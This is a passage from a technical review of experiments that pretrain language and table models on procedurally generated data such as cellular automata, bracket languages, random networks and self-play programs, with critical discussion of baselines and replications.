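The gain of 2.3 points on BLiMP is larger than any that Hu and colleagues found, although Jiang and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between seeds. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, 82 million tokens of UNION replaced 2.1 billion tokens of C4 (about a third of the corpus) or 2.5 billion tokens of code (a quarter of the corpus). Each procedural token replaced about 26 tokens of web text, down from 140. This is still a short run, since the model was trained on only five tokens of C4 per weight.

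Most benchmark results moved in the same direction by smaller amounts. After further training on Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 32.3 instead of 33.0. Accuracy in completing Python code rose from 60.5% to 62.1%. On two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, scores rose by less than a point, and the HellaSwag score of 28.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On GLUE, the scores for judging grammaticality and recognizing paraphrases fell slightly. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the small code model solved a few problems after procedural training, while the baseline solved none in up to 80 attempts. With scores this close to zero, the difference is weak evidence of how well a competent programming model would do.

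### Combining exercises

If models learn different things from different exercises, a mixture should work better than any one of them. Jiang and colleagues mixed SET and UNION in several proportions, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. They began each sequence with a label naming its exercise. Many mixtures led to lower perplexity on text or code than either exercise alone.

They also combined parts of two models, taking the attention layers from one trained on SET and the remaining layers, which process each position separately, from one trained on rule 110. After training on the test tasks, this hybrid averaged 89% over retrieval, sorting and two kinds of addition, compared with 81% for the attention layers from SET alone and 57% for random weights. The hybrid has only two layers, however, and Jiang and colleagues did not try combining layers this way before training on text.

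The benefit extends to image models. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) spent 1% of an image classifier's training budget on k-Dyck, which raised its ImageNet-1K accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. They equate this effect to that of 28% of the images. An existing method that sets the initial attention weights without training reached 78.7%, so much of the gain may be possible without k-Dyck.

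### The neural cellular automaton, step by step

Jiang and colleagues use one automaton rule throughout. Lee and colleagues draw a new one for every sequence. Their generator works as follows.

1. **Draw a rule.** The generator fills a small neural network with random weights, about 600 in all. The network takes in a cell and its eight neighbours and gives a score to each of ten possible states. It never trains, and its weights stay fixed for the whole sequence.

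2. **Fill the first grid.** Each cell of a 12 × 12 grid gets one of the ten states at random. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every cell has eight neighbours.

3. **Run the rule.** All 144 cells change at once, and the generator repeats this to produce a series of grids. A cell almost always takes the state with the highest score. Chance matters only when two scores are nearly equal.

4. **Cut each grid into patches.** A patch is a 2 × 2 square of cells, so a grid has 36 of them. Four cells with ten states each can form 10⁴ = 10,000 different patches, and each patch becomes one token. For example, the states 3, 0, 7 and 1 become token 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,703.

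5. **Write out the sequence.** The patches follow each other row by row, with one marker before each grid and one after it.

6. **Filter.** The generator compresses the sequence with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. If the result is more than 50% of the original size, it keeps the sequence. Otherwise it starts again with a new rule. This removes grids that freeze or settle into simple repetition.

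Each grid takes up 36 + 2 = 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds 53 complete grids. For their models with 1.6 billion weights, Lee and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, which hold 26 complete grids.

To predict these tokens, a model has to find the relevant patches in the previous grid and infer the rule that updates them. The next state of a patch depends on a 4 × 4 block of cells in the previous grid, which touches nine patches. The same patch in the previous grid lies 38 tokens back, and away from the edges its neighbours lie between 31 and 45 tokens back. Nine cells with ten possible states each can form a billion different neighbourhoods, but 53 grids contain at most 7,488 updates, so the model can't rely on having seen each neighbourhood before and has to generalize.

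### Gains on text and reasoning

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion weights on 164 million tokens of cellular automata data, then on web text, code or mathematical web pages. They made all the first phases equally long and discarded the embeddings after each one. The table gives the final perplexity, averaged over four seeds.

| First phase | OpenWebText (web pages) | CodeParrot (code) | OpenWebMath (mathematics) |
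|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 14.66 | 1.89 | 8.16 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |

Training on the automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. It clearly beat training on brackets for web text and mathematics, but the two were nearly equal for code, perhaps because code contains so many brackets. The variation between seeds was far smaller than the gains on web text.

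The effect of model size differed between datasets. On OpenWebText, the gain fell from 8.6% at 400 million weights to 5.8% at 3 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, it rose from 4% at 1.6 billion weights to 6% at 3 billion, and the larger model reached the baseline's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens. That last run is the paper's best evidence that the benefit lasts, because it used 98 billion tokens of text, or 33 per weight. The 1.6-billion-weight runs on web pages, code and mathematics stopped at 2 to 8 tokens per weight. All these gains are meaningful only if the baseline is fair, though. Stern and colleagues reproduced an improvement of 5.4%, but it vanished when they drew the initial token embeddings at a smaller scale.

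Lee and colleagues then trained another set of models on ten times as much text, starting with 1.6 billion tokens of C4 or FineWeb-Edu, and kept the trained embeddings. The models that had seen 164 million tokens of automata still ended about 5% ahead of the FineWeb-Edu models on OpenWebText. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text first learns shallow local patterns, while a model trained on automata has to infer a rule from the start.

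A weak control is at least as likely an explanation. The automata beat the baseline by about 6% and the text control by about 5%, so 1.6 billion extra tokens of text brought an improvement of only about 1%, which is very little given a main corpus of 9 billion tokens. The control run reset its optimizer between the phases, and such a reset raised the final loss when Stern and colleagues tried it on text. The comparison shows that automata beat a separate first phase of text, but not that they beat the same text in one uninterrupted run.

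The gains in reasoning were modest. The tests allow a model several attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the automaton model solved 4.4% at the first attempt and 37.9% within 32, compared with 3.8% and 36.6% for the baseline. These differences are statistically significant, but the automaton model's advantage over the brackets model is not. On HumanEval, a programming test, the automaton model scored 7.5% with one attempt and the baseline 6.8%, a difference just short of significance. With 32 attempts, the baseline scored slightly higher.

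The largest difference appeared on BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied puzzles. With four attempts, the automaton model scored 36.5% and the baseline 25.9%, but with one attempt they scored 15.0% and 15.4%. Better reasoning should normally improve the first attempt too. Some of the puzzles are multiple-choice, so a model can also gain from extra attempts just by varying its answers more, even though Lee and colleagues adjusted the scores for guessing.

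### Matching the automata to the domain

Lee and colleagues scored each automaton with gzip, so they could vary complexity while leaving the rest of the generator unchanged. They sorted the sequences into four bands by compressed size (20–30%, 30–40%, 40–50% and more than 50% of the original) and trained a model on each. The most complex band, above 50%, worked best for web text, while the 30–40% band worked best for code. The corpora differ in the same way, with OpenWebText compressing to 60–70% of its original size and CodeParrot to 32%. Lee and colleagues propose that generated data work best when their complexity matches that of the target domain.

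This experiment shows more directly than any other that the designer of a generator can tune the bias it gives a model, because changing one setting changed which kind of data the model then learned best. The evidence for the matching principle is much weaker, since it rests on only two corpora and any two points fit some trend. Lee and colleagues write that mathematics also favours complex automata, but their comparison of bands covers only web text and code. They promise at least two seeds for such side experiments, compared with four for the main results. The text and code runs also used different learning rates and amounts of data. The best band for web text was the highest one they tried, so the optimum for web text could lie anywhere above 50%.

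Another of their experiments is evidence against this. Automata with more cell states are more complex by the gzip measure, so more states ought to work better for web text. With 10 or 15 states, however, the benefit levelled off as the first phase grew longer, while with 2 states it kept increasing. Complexity clearly matters, but gzip does not capture the aspect of it that helps. A convincing test would be to predict the best band for a new corpus from its compressibility before training any model on it.

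Even then, the tuning would affect only a broad preference. The experiment measured how well a model predicts code or web pages in general. It did not show that a designer can produce a chosen grammatical rule or habit by adjusting the automata.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that automata can be too complex. They pretrained small models on automata made of rows of cells instead of grids, then trained them on English, Dutch and Chinese, with five seeds. Automata with 16 states lowered the loss on text, while those with 256 states, whose patterns are noisier, gave an early advantage that was gone after 220 million tokens.

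Veitsman and colleagues also tested whether generated words need to vary in frequency as much as real words do. Lee and colleagues had pointed out that their automata show this unevenness, producing a few very common tokens and many rare ones. For sentences generated from a grammar, the loss curves coincided whether word frequencies were even or uneven. None of the symbolic datasets consistently improved results on language benchmarks, and an initial training phase on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any of them.

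### Random recurrent networks and noisy text

Web text contains advertisements, directory listings and garbled pages, and filters never remove all of them. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, asked whether a first phase on generated data helps a model cope with what remains. Their generator is a collection of 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights, none of which ever trains. For each sequence, it picks one network and a random first token. The network keeps a memory h of 64 numbers and updates it after every token:

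hₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + W·hₜ₋₁

scores for the next token = C·hₜ

Here x indicates the most recent token, and A, W and C are fixed tables of random numbers. The generator turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token from the full 50,304-token text vocabulary, and feeds it back in. It scales W so that a token's influence fades by roughly a tenth with each step.

The sequences are meant to look like noise but contain dependencies a model can learn. With the settings in the paper, they should be almost pure noise, because the entries of A are so small that the scores for different tokens would differ by only about 0.01. Each token's probability would then be within about 1% of 1/50,304, and even a perfect predictor would gain only 0.00005 nats per token over a uniform guess. Either the program scales its weights differently from the description, or the benefit does not come from learning these dependencies.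 The experiments favour the first explanation, since uniformly random tokens helped much less.

Guo and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on C4 after replacing some of the training sequences with random tokens. They measured the loss on clean text, averaged over three seeds.

| First phase | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.627 | 3.659 | 3.719 | 3.818 |
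| Random tokens | 3.621 | 3.654 | 3.710 | 3.792 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.619 | 3.645 | 3.703 | 3.798 |
| Clean C4 text | 3.613 | 3.635 | 3.703 | 3.786 |
| Recurrent networks | 3.603 | 3.628 | 3.681 | 3.761 |

The recurrent networks were best at every noise level, and their advantage over the baseline grew from 0.024 to 0.057. Guo and colleagues describe this as robustness to noise. The advantage may also have grown because there was less real text, since a run with 50% noise contains only half as much and pre-pretraining tends to help most when text is scarce.

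Another of their experiments separates the two effects. They doubled the length of the runs, so a model with 50% noise saw as much real text as the original model without noise. Its advantage was 0.031, close to the noiseless run's 0.024, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. Most of the apparent robustness therefore seems to come from the shortage of real text. Tests on naturally noisy web pages avoid this problem because both sets of pages had the same number of tokens. The gain was again larger on the noisier set, although noisy pages may also contain less that a model can learn from.

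The attention patterns show how the models came to differ. Guo and colleagues measured how much attention each corrupted token pays to earlier corrupted tokens. At the start of training on text, models that had trained on the recurrent networks paid more attention to these earlier tokens than the baseline did. Within 2,000 steps, they paid less. The first phase changed what the models learned from noisy text, but had not itself taught them to ignore noise.

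The generator's complexity mattered here as well. Networks with a memory of 16 to 64 numbers worked best, and the benefit nearly disappeared with 512 or 1,024. Using one or ten networks gave little benefit, while using 100 or more gave most of it, so variety seems to help. Guo and colleagues built imitations of the sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or runs of three, as Hu and colleagues had done with brackets. These imitations lowered the loss by at most 0.014, compared with 0.026 to 0.052 for the real sequences.

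The largest claim is that a billion-weight model, after training on 65 million tokens from the recurrent networks, matched the baseline's final loss with 49% less text when 15% of the training sequences were noise. Its final loss was 0.10 to 0.15 lower than the baseline's at every noise level tested, including zero. Hu and colleagues had trained a model of the same size on the same corpus for the same number of steps, and training it first on k-Shuffle Dyck lowered its loss by only about 0.02. The recurrent networks may produce better training data, but at 160 million weights their advantage over k-Shuffle Dyck was just 0.016 on clean text. More likely, the billion-weight baseline trained unusually badly, which would inflate the gain from any first phase that gave the model a better start.

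## Models trained only on generated data

The experiments described so far used generated data to prepare a model for training on text. Some researchers instead train a model only on generated data and then test it on natural data. Such a model can't have learned facts about the world in training, so its correct predictions must rely on what it learned from the generated data or on the passage it is given.

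### Solomonoff induction

Most of this work goes back to a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns a weight to every program that some fixed computer can run. A program of N bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴺ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the predictor discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print that symbol next.

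Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs match. One has 10 bits and repeats 01 forever. The other has 13 bits and prints 0101 followed by only ones. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the first program no longer matches and only the second remains.

This predictor learns quickly from any source that a short program can describe. If the shortest program for an endless sequence has N bits, the predictor makes fewer than N mistakes in total. But no computer can run it, because no procedure can always determine whether a program that has stopped printing output will print more. The weights also depend on the programming language, since the same program may be short in one language and long in another. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether the theory justifies a preference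 for simple explanations and whether it is a suitable ideal for machine learning.

### Sampling random programs

Tossing a coin for each bit samples programs according to these weights, since it produces a particular N-bit program with probability 2⁻ᴺ. A network trained to predict the output of programs sampled this way should therefore approximate Solomonoff's predictor, by the Bayesian argument that applies to any generator.

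Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks this way, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. As these limits grow, the distribution of outputs approaches Solomonoff's, but any fixed limit excludes programs that need longer to produce something interesting. Under mild conditions, the theory still holds when the programs don't follow the coin-toss weights exactly, as long as every program has some chance of appearing. A better sampling scheme made interesting programs 137 times as common.

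The trained transformers did slightly better than untrained guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, but failed on sequences longer than those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not test them on text. They point out that a random program is extremely unlikely to print anything like a book, whereas people write ordinary training text, which suits the tasks they care about.

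Good average predictions don't establish that a network has become a Solomonoff predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a network can reach a low loss without weighting programs by their length. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg went further in 2018 and concluded that no computable approximation keeps any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties.

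In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how badly a network with a small average training error can predict a single source. Suppose one sequence in a million begins in a way that is typical of a certain source, and the network guesses blindly for the next 1,000 binary symbols whenever it sees that beginning. This raises its average loss by at most 0.001 bits per sequence (1,000 bits in a millionth of cases), which would hardly be noticeable in training, yet the network would be useless on that source for those 1,000 symbols. In general, a gap of η bits between the network and the ideal predictor can add an error of about η/w on a source with prior probability w, although the average over all sources rises by no more than about η.

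English is presumably one of the sources that a generator of random programs rarely produces. Li and Teng show that the guarantee for a rare family improves if a fixed share of the training data comes from it. This is a reason to mix text into the training data, but the model would then no longer be trained only on generated data.

### Random networks applied repeatedly

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaced the programs with small recurrent networks (LSTMs) that have random weights. The method has four steps.

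1. **Fill a buffer.** Half of the initial sequences repeat one random character and half are pure noise. All are 512 characters long, with 256 possible characters.
2. **Draw a random LSTM.** It reads sequences from the buffer and writes new ones that depend on them.
3. **Put the output back.** The new sequences replace the old ones, apart from a few that the generator resets to constants or noise. A later LSTM may process the same sequence again, so some sequences have passed through many networks.
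4. **Train a transformer.** It learns to predict sequences picked at random from the buffer.

Bloem proves that, under certain conditions, each further pass makes the data at least as rich as before, meaning that the new distribution gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its old probability. One condition is that the networks include one that copies its input unchanged. A second theorem concerns a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. If the networks include one that carries out a single step of this machine, and others that set up its tapes and read off the answer, then n + 2 passes cover everything the machine can print in n steps.

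The fixed fraction in the second theorem shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If one LSTM in a million carried out the right step, each step would add about 20 bits of loss, and 100 steps would add 2,000. Blind guessing on a 512-character sequence gives a total loss of only 4,096 bits. The proof shows only that the chance of drawing such an LSTM is above zero, so the added loss could be far higher. The theorem also doesn't extend to programs with unlimited running time, and Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for the method as implemented.

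The transformers were trained on about 20 million generated sequences. On Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of code, they did better than blind guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. They also beat a Markov model, a weak baseline for language that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones, using statistics from the same 512 characters of context. On most of the artificial test data, including six-bit strings followed by their reversals, the transformers failed to beat the Markov model.

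Bloem then trained one of these models further on Wikipedia and on the Linux source code. It reached roughly the same final loss as a model with random starting weights, but about a million sequences sooner. Pretraining had taken 20 million generated sequences, which Bloem leaves out of the comparison because one pretrained model can serve many tasks. At this rate, the model would have to serve about 20 tasks to save as many sequences as pretraining used, before counting the computation needed to run the random LSTMs.

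### Self-play

Most random programs are dull, so Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, train a generator network to find better ones for a learner network. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights. The generator writes short programs, a universal machine runs them, and the learner predicts the bytes they print. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations, and every possible string of instructions is a valid program.

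The generator needs a reward that doesn't depend on natural data. Rewarding it for sequences that are hard to predict would fail, because a program can always make its output harder by printing random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs whose output would push the learner's weights along the line on which they have recently been moving:

reward = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

L(y) is the learner's loss on the program's output y, and ∇L(y) lists how strongly that loss responds to each weight. θ_now is the current weights and θ_half is the weights from halfway through training so far, so in round 1,000, θ_half is the weights from round 500. P rescales each weight's movement by the optimizer's current step size. The angle brackets mean to multiply matching entries and add the results.

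Suppose the learner has two weights, P is 1 for both, and the difference θ_half − θ_now is (0.4, 0). A sequence with gradient (2, 0) scores 0.8. A sequence with gradient (0, 5) scores 0, although it would change the weights more. Sequences the learner already predicts well have gradients near zero, and noise should have gradients with no consistent direction, so both score low.

By round 512, the generator had found programs that print Fibonacci numbers. Cowsik and colleagues found none among 164 million programs drawn at random. The table gives losses in bits per byte for learners with a million weights, with predictions averaged over four runs. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

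| Test data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal proofs | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |

The reward explains only part of the improvement on text. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, so that the rewards no longer identified useful ones, the loss was 5.96, still about three-quarters of the way from 7.75 to 5.34. The shuffled version kept the rest of the procedure, including the reuse and mutation of old programs, which may help by themselves.

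Cowsik and colleagues trained models of up to 24 million weights on up to 34 billion generated tokens, and losses fell steadily as compute increased. They fitted the curve L(C) = E + A·C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute and E is the level at which the loss would flatten out. On web text, b was 0.123, so ten times the compute reduces the gap between the loss and E by about 25%. Published values of b for models trained on text lie between 0.048 and 0.099, which correspond to reductions of 10% to 20%.

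These exponents don't imply that self-play will catch up with training on text, because E differs between the two. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher E for self-play, since no amount of it can supply what they call contingent information, such as English words or geographical facts. In their account, natural data supply both this information and general patterns such as copying and recursion, while self-play supplies only the patterns. The account predicts the shape of the curve only because they assume that the supply of general patterns itself grows as a power of compute.

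A model that has never seen English still predicts it much worse than a model trained on text. A loss of 5.34 bits per byte is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 40 byte values. The 160-million-weight baseline of Hu and colleagues had a loss of 3.78 nats per token on web text. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.4 bits per byte, or fewer than three equally likely candidates. Part of the gap is due to size, since the baseline is 160 times larger, and the larger self-play models also do better than 5.34.

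Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on strings from small random grammars, with a new grammar for each sequence. These models did better on text and code than the models trained on self-play, which did better on images, music and speech. The self-play models were also better at picking up new tasks from examples in their input. After about eight examples of adding two bytes, for instance, they had begun to add correctly. "Zero data" is a slightly too strong description, because the researchers chose the learning rates and other settings by measuring the loss on web text and DNA.

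Starting ordinary training from a self-play model helped more with sound and images than with text. On sound recordings, a self-play model needed 320 million tokens to converge, while a model starting from random weights needed 496 million. On images, they needed 421 million and 588 million. On text, the self-play model learned faster at first, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the end of training. These comparisons don't include the compute used for self-play.

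A learned generator is also harder to describe than a fixed one. A fixed generator of random programs keeps choosing instructions at random until it draws the end marker, and this rule determines the probability of every program. In self-play, the probabilities depend on the weights of a network that changes every round in response to the learner, and on which old programs the procedure reuses or mutates. Researchers can still read and rerun the program behind a particular sequence, but they would have to repeat the whole training run to work out how often a given kind of sequence will appear.

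### TabPFN, a model for tables

Training on generated data alone has worked best for tables. In a typical task, each row describes something such as a patient or a house, and the goal is to predict the values missing from some rows of one column. TabPFN takes the complete and incomplete rows as input and returns a probability distribution for each missing value. Its weights do not change when it receives a new table.

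The generator builds random causal models, in which some variables are random and others depend on them through random functions plus noise. It records many draws of these variables as rows and picks one variable as the target. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), pretraining uses about 130 million such data sets. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes later versions that add common defects of real tables, including missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns.

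The latest version, from September 2026, has 220 million weights and handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to its maker's own report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). In that report, a variant that uses more computation for each prediction ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. The standard model is 130 Elo points ahead of AutoGluon, a system that automatically tunes and combines many models, and takes a fifth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about two comparisons in three. Google's TabFM, the next best model in the report, is 84 points behind. TabFM is also trained on synthetic tables, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

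TabPFN is weaker on data that differ systematically from the rows it receives. On a harder benchmark, carefully tuned conventional networks still outperform it on very large tables and when the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Prior Labs adjusted the generator to produce more grouped data and more tables with many columns, and results on such tables improved. The company changed the network at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the generator alone.

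Real tables can still help. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a model that is competitive after training on real tables and a study in which further training on real tables improved an earlier version of TabPFN.

### Why tables suit generated data better than language

Most of the information a model needs to predict a table's missing values is in the table itself. If 1,000 rows relate blood pressure to age and weight, the model can infer the relationship from them, so training only has to teach it how to make such inferences. Predicting text depends much more on knowledge from outside the passage. For example, the words "The capital of France is" don't contain the answer "Paris", and a model can't learn it from randomly generated programs.

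Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor would have this problem. The bound on its number of mistakes grows with the length of the shortest program for the source, and a program that writes English as people do would need a large vocabulary and many facts. A few hundred characters of context are far too few to supply them. The relationships between columns in a real table are often much simpler, and a designer can make similar ones common in the generated data.

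When tables contain text, TabPFN needs another method to convert it into numbers. On a benchmark that combines tables with free text and images, the standard model receives the text as lists of numbers from a separate network trained on human writing. For shorter entries such as names and addresses, TabPFN beat the published competing methods with just weighted word counts.

A conventional model for tables usually learns from one table alone, so training on millions of artificial tables gives TabPFN an advantage. But a model of English trained only on generated data competes with models trained on a large part of the web.

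*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies TabPFN's method to text by training a model on sequences generated by random causal models. Its generator targets the kind of structure expected in language, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues drew from all possible programs. The model must still infer everything about a particular language, including the vocabulary and the facts, from the passage it receives.

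## Replications, larger models and equal compute

Between August and October 2026, four groups tested how well the benefit of training on procedural data before text holds up with better-tuned baselines, larger models, more random seeds and languages other than English. They reached very different conclusions.

### The scale of the embeddings

Stern and colleagues first repeated an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained a transformer with 400 million weights on 164 million tokens of cellular automata and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. This lowered perplexity by 5.4% compared with the baseline, whereas the original experiment had lowered it by 8.6%. They attribute the difference to details they had to guess, such as the number of layers.

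Stern and colleagues then changed one setting, the standard deviation of the random numbers that initially fill the token embeddings. The original code uses 1 for the embeddings and 0.02 for the layers, and they used 0.02 for both. Perplexities in the table are scaled so that the original baseline's is 100.

| Initial scale of the embeddings | No first phase | Automata first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
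| 0.02 | 91.0 | about 91 |

With smaller embeddings, the baseline improved by 9.0%, more than the automata had improved it, and the automata no longer made a measurable difference.

Stern and colleagues did not test why the scale matters so much. One possible reason is that each transformer layer adds its output to the token's embedding. If the embeddings are very large, the first layers' outputs may have little effect until training enlarges them, and an initial phase of training on almost any data could enlarge them somewhat in advance. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that better-scaled weights account for much of the gain from procedural tasks.

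The reproduction is incomplete because Stern and colleagues did not search for the best length of the automata phase at the smaller scale. They also tried a third initialization, which they call spectral. It sets the scale of each weight matrix from its dimensions and starts each layer's output at zero. This also improved the baseline and narrowed the gap, but by less than the smaller embeddings did.

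In the November 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues write that the benefits are "not fragile artifacts of initialization". Their evidence is that the advantage appeared in models of 400 million to 3 billion weights and that the 3-billion-weight model kept it through 98 billion tokens of text. But a handicap in the baseline can last just as long. In the reproduction, the larger embeddings still set the baseline back by 9% after 22 tokens of text per weight. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) for every method, but not the initialization. Persistence alone therefore does not answer the objection, though a 3-billion-weight run with smaller embeddings would.

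### When procedural data come on top of the text

Stern and colleagues next ran additive comparisons with a model of 336 million weights. They tried the spectral initialization and the two from the studies that introduced the automata and the brackets. The brackets were k-Shuffle Dyck with 128 types. They searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method. Lee and a co-author suggested trying a second optimizer in the procedural phase, which improved its results when text was scarce.

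With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata beat the best baseline under any initialization. With a billion tokens, the spectral initialization gave every method its lowest loss, and the procedural phase then changed the loss by no more than the variation between seeds. The procedural phase still helped under the other two initializations, but a researcher using either of them could do at least as well by switching to the spectral initialization and leaving out the procedural phase.

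The settings that the search selected are consistent with this result. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the best learning rate for the automata phase was 0.004 or 0.006. With a billion tokens, the best procedural phases hardly changed the weights. The automata phase used a learning rate of 0.000006, over 3,000 times smaller than the rate for text, and the bracket phase used the same rate for about 20 steps.

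### When procedural data replace text

The compute-matched experiments covered three situations. In the first, text was scarce, and the models could only reuse the same 100 million tokens. Stern and colleagues used 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute for procedural data, and all three shares raised the loss. However, at the model sizes they used, the baseline would have made only about three passes over its text, and they cite a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text. Procedural data might do better when the alternative is a tenth or twentieth pass over the same text.

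In the second situation, text was plentiful. Stern and colleagues searched for the best model size as well as the best learning rates for each method at each of three compute budgets. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, averaged over three seeds.

| Use of the compute | Smallest budget | 3 times as much | 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on text | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 1% on automata | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
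| 1% on brackets | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| 5% on text from another source | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |

The differences are small, but the baseline's own results show what they mean. Between the first two budgets, its loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.054. A text-only run with 5% less compute should therefore reach

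0.9794 × 0.95^(−0.054) ≈ 0.9821

The models that used this 5% for brackets or automata ended slightly higher, at 0.9828 and 0.9830. The procedural phase thus seems to have contributed nothing, which is a stronger result than contributing less than the text it replaced. Stern and colleagues also wrote their own procedural language, DeclRef, in which a document assigns values to names and later refers back to them, but it did no better. They found no method whose loss fell significantly faster with compute than the baseline's. A faster fall would have been a reason to expect an advantage at larger budgets.

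In the third situation, a long run, models with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, or 57 per weight. For the tested models, half a billion of these tokens were automata or brackets. Final losses were very close. On DCLM CORE, an average of 22 tasks on a scale where guessing scores zero, the baseline scored 26.3%, the automata model 26.4% and the bracket model 26.2%, with a variation of about 0.9 points between seeds. Because the procedural data replaced only 1% of the text, the tested models saw almost as much text as the baseline, so the run also counts against a sizeable additive benefit at this scale. The compute budget limited Stern and colleagues to tuning only the learning rates, with one seed per rate, but they tuned them for the baseline and the tested models alike.

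They suspect that the models forget what they learned from the procedural data once training switches to text.

### Larger models and longer runs

Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with models of up to 7 billion weights. They compared four kinds of text: C4 and the three mixtures that other groups had assembled to train SmolLM3, Marin and OLMo3. The mixtures are 77% to 93% web text, along with code, mathematics and, in OLMo3, academic papers. They trained each model on about a billion tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck and then on 21 billion tokens of text.

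Their main measure was the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science questions, everyday reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. They did not report loss on text. The table gives the change in percentage points from the baseline, averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

| Text | 500 million weights | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
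| SmolLM3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Marin | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| OLMo3 | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Each of these figures comes from one run with brackets and one without, except the figure for the 3-billion-weight model on Marin, which Yamaguchi and colleagues trained with three seeds. The three gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so that result is not luck. Six checkpoints from one run do less to rule out luck, because they share the same starting weights and data order.

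A first phase on unused text changed the average by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the three sizes. A first phase on brackets used as much compute and gave an average about one point higher than the text did at each size. This is close to a compute-matched comparison, but the text run included an optimizer reset, which may have weakened it as a control.

Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain the weak results on OLMo3. They raised the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17%, which also lowered its share of web text to OLMo3's level, and the brackets still gave a gain of 2.0 points. Removing all the web text from Marin reduced the gain to 0.2 points, but that can't be the cause on OLMo3, which is mostly web text.

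The baseline scores suggest that the problem may lie elsewhere. On Marin, the average rose from 47.2 at 500 million weights to 50.7 at 1 billion and 54.3 at 3 billion. On OLMo3, the averages at the same sizes were 42.5, 43.7 and 42.8. If six times as many weights bring almost no improvement, something other than size is limiting the OLMo3 models, and it may well limit any benefit from brackets too.

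Three longer runs tested whether the gain fades.

| Run | Text tokens | Average gain over the run | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, C4 | 100 billion | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| 3 billion weights, Marin | 100 billion | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| 7 billion weights, Marin | 75.5 billion | +0.6 | +1.0 |

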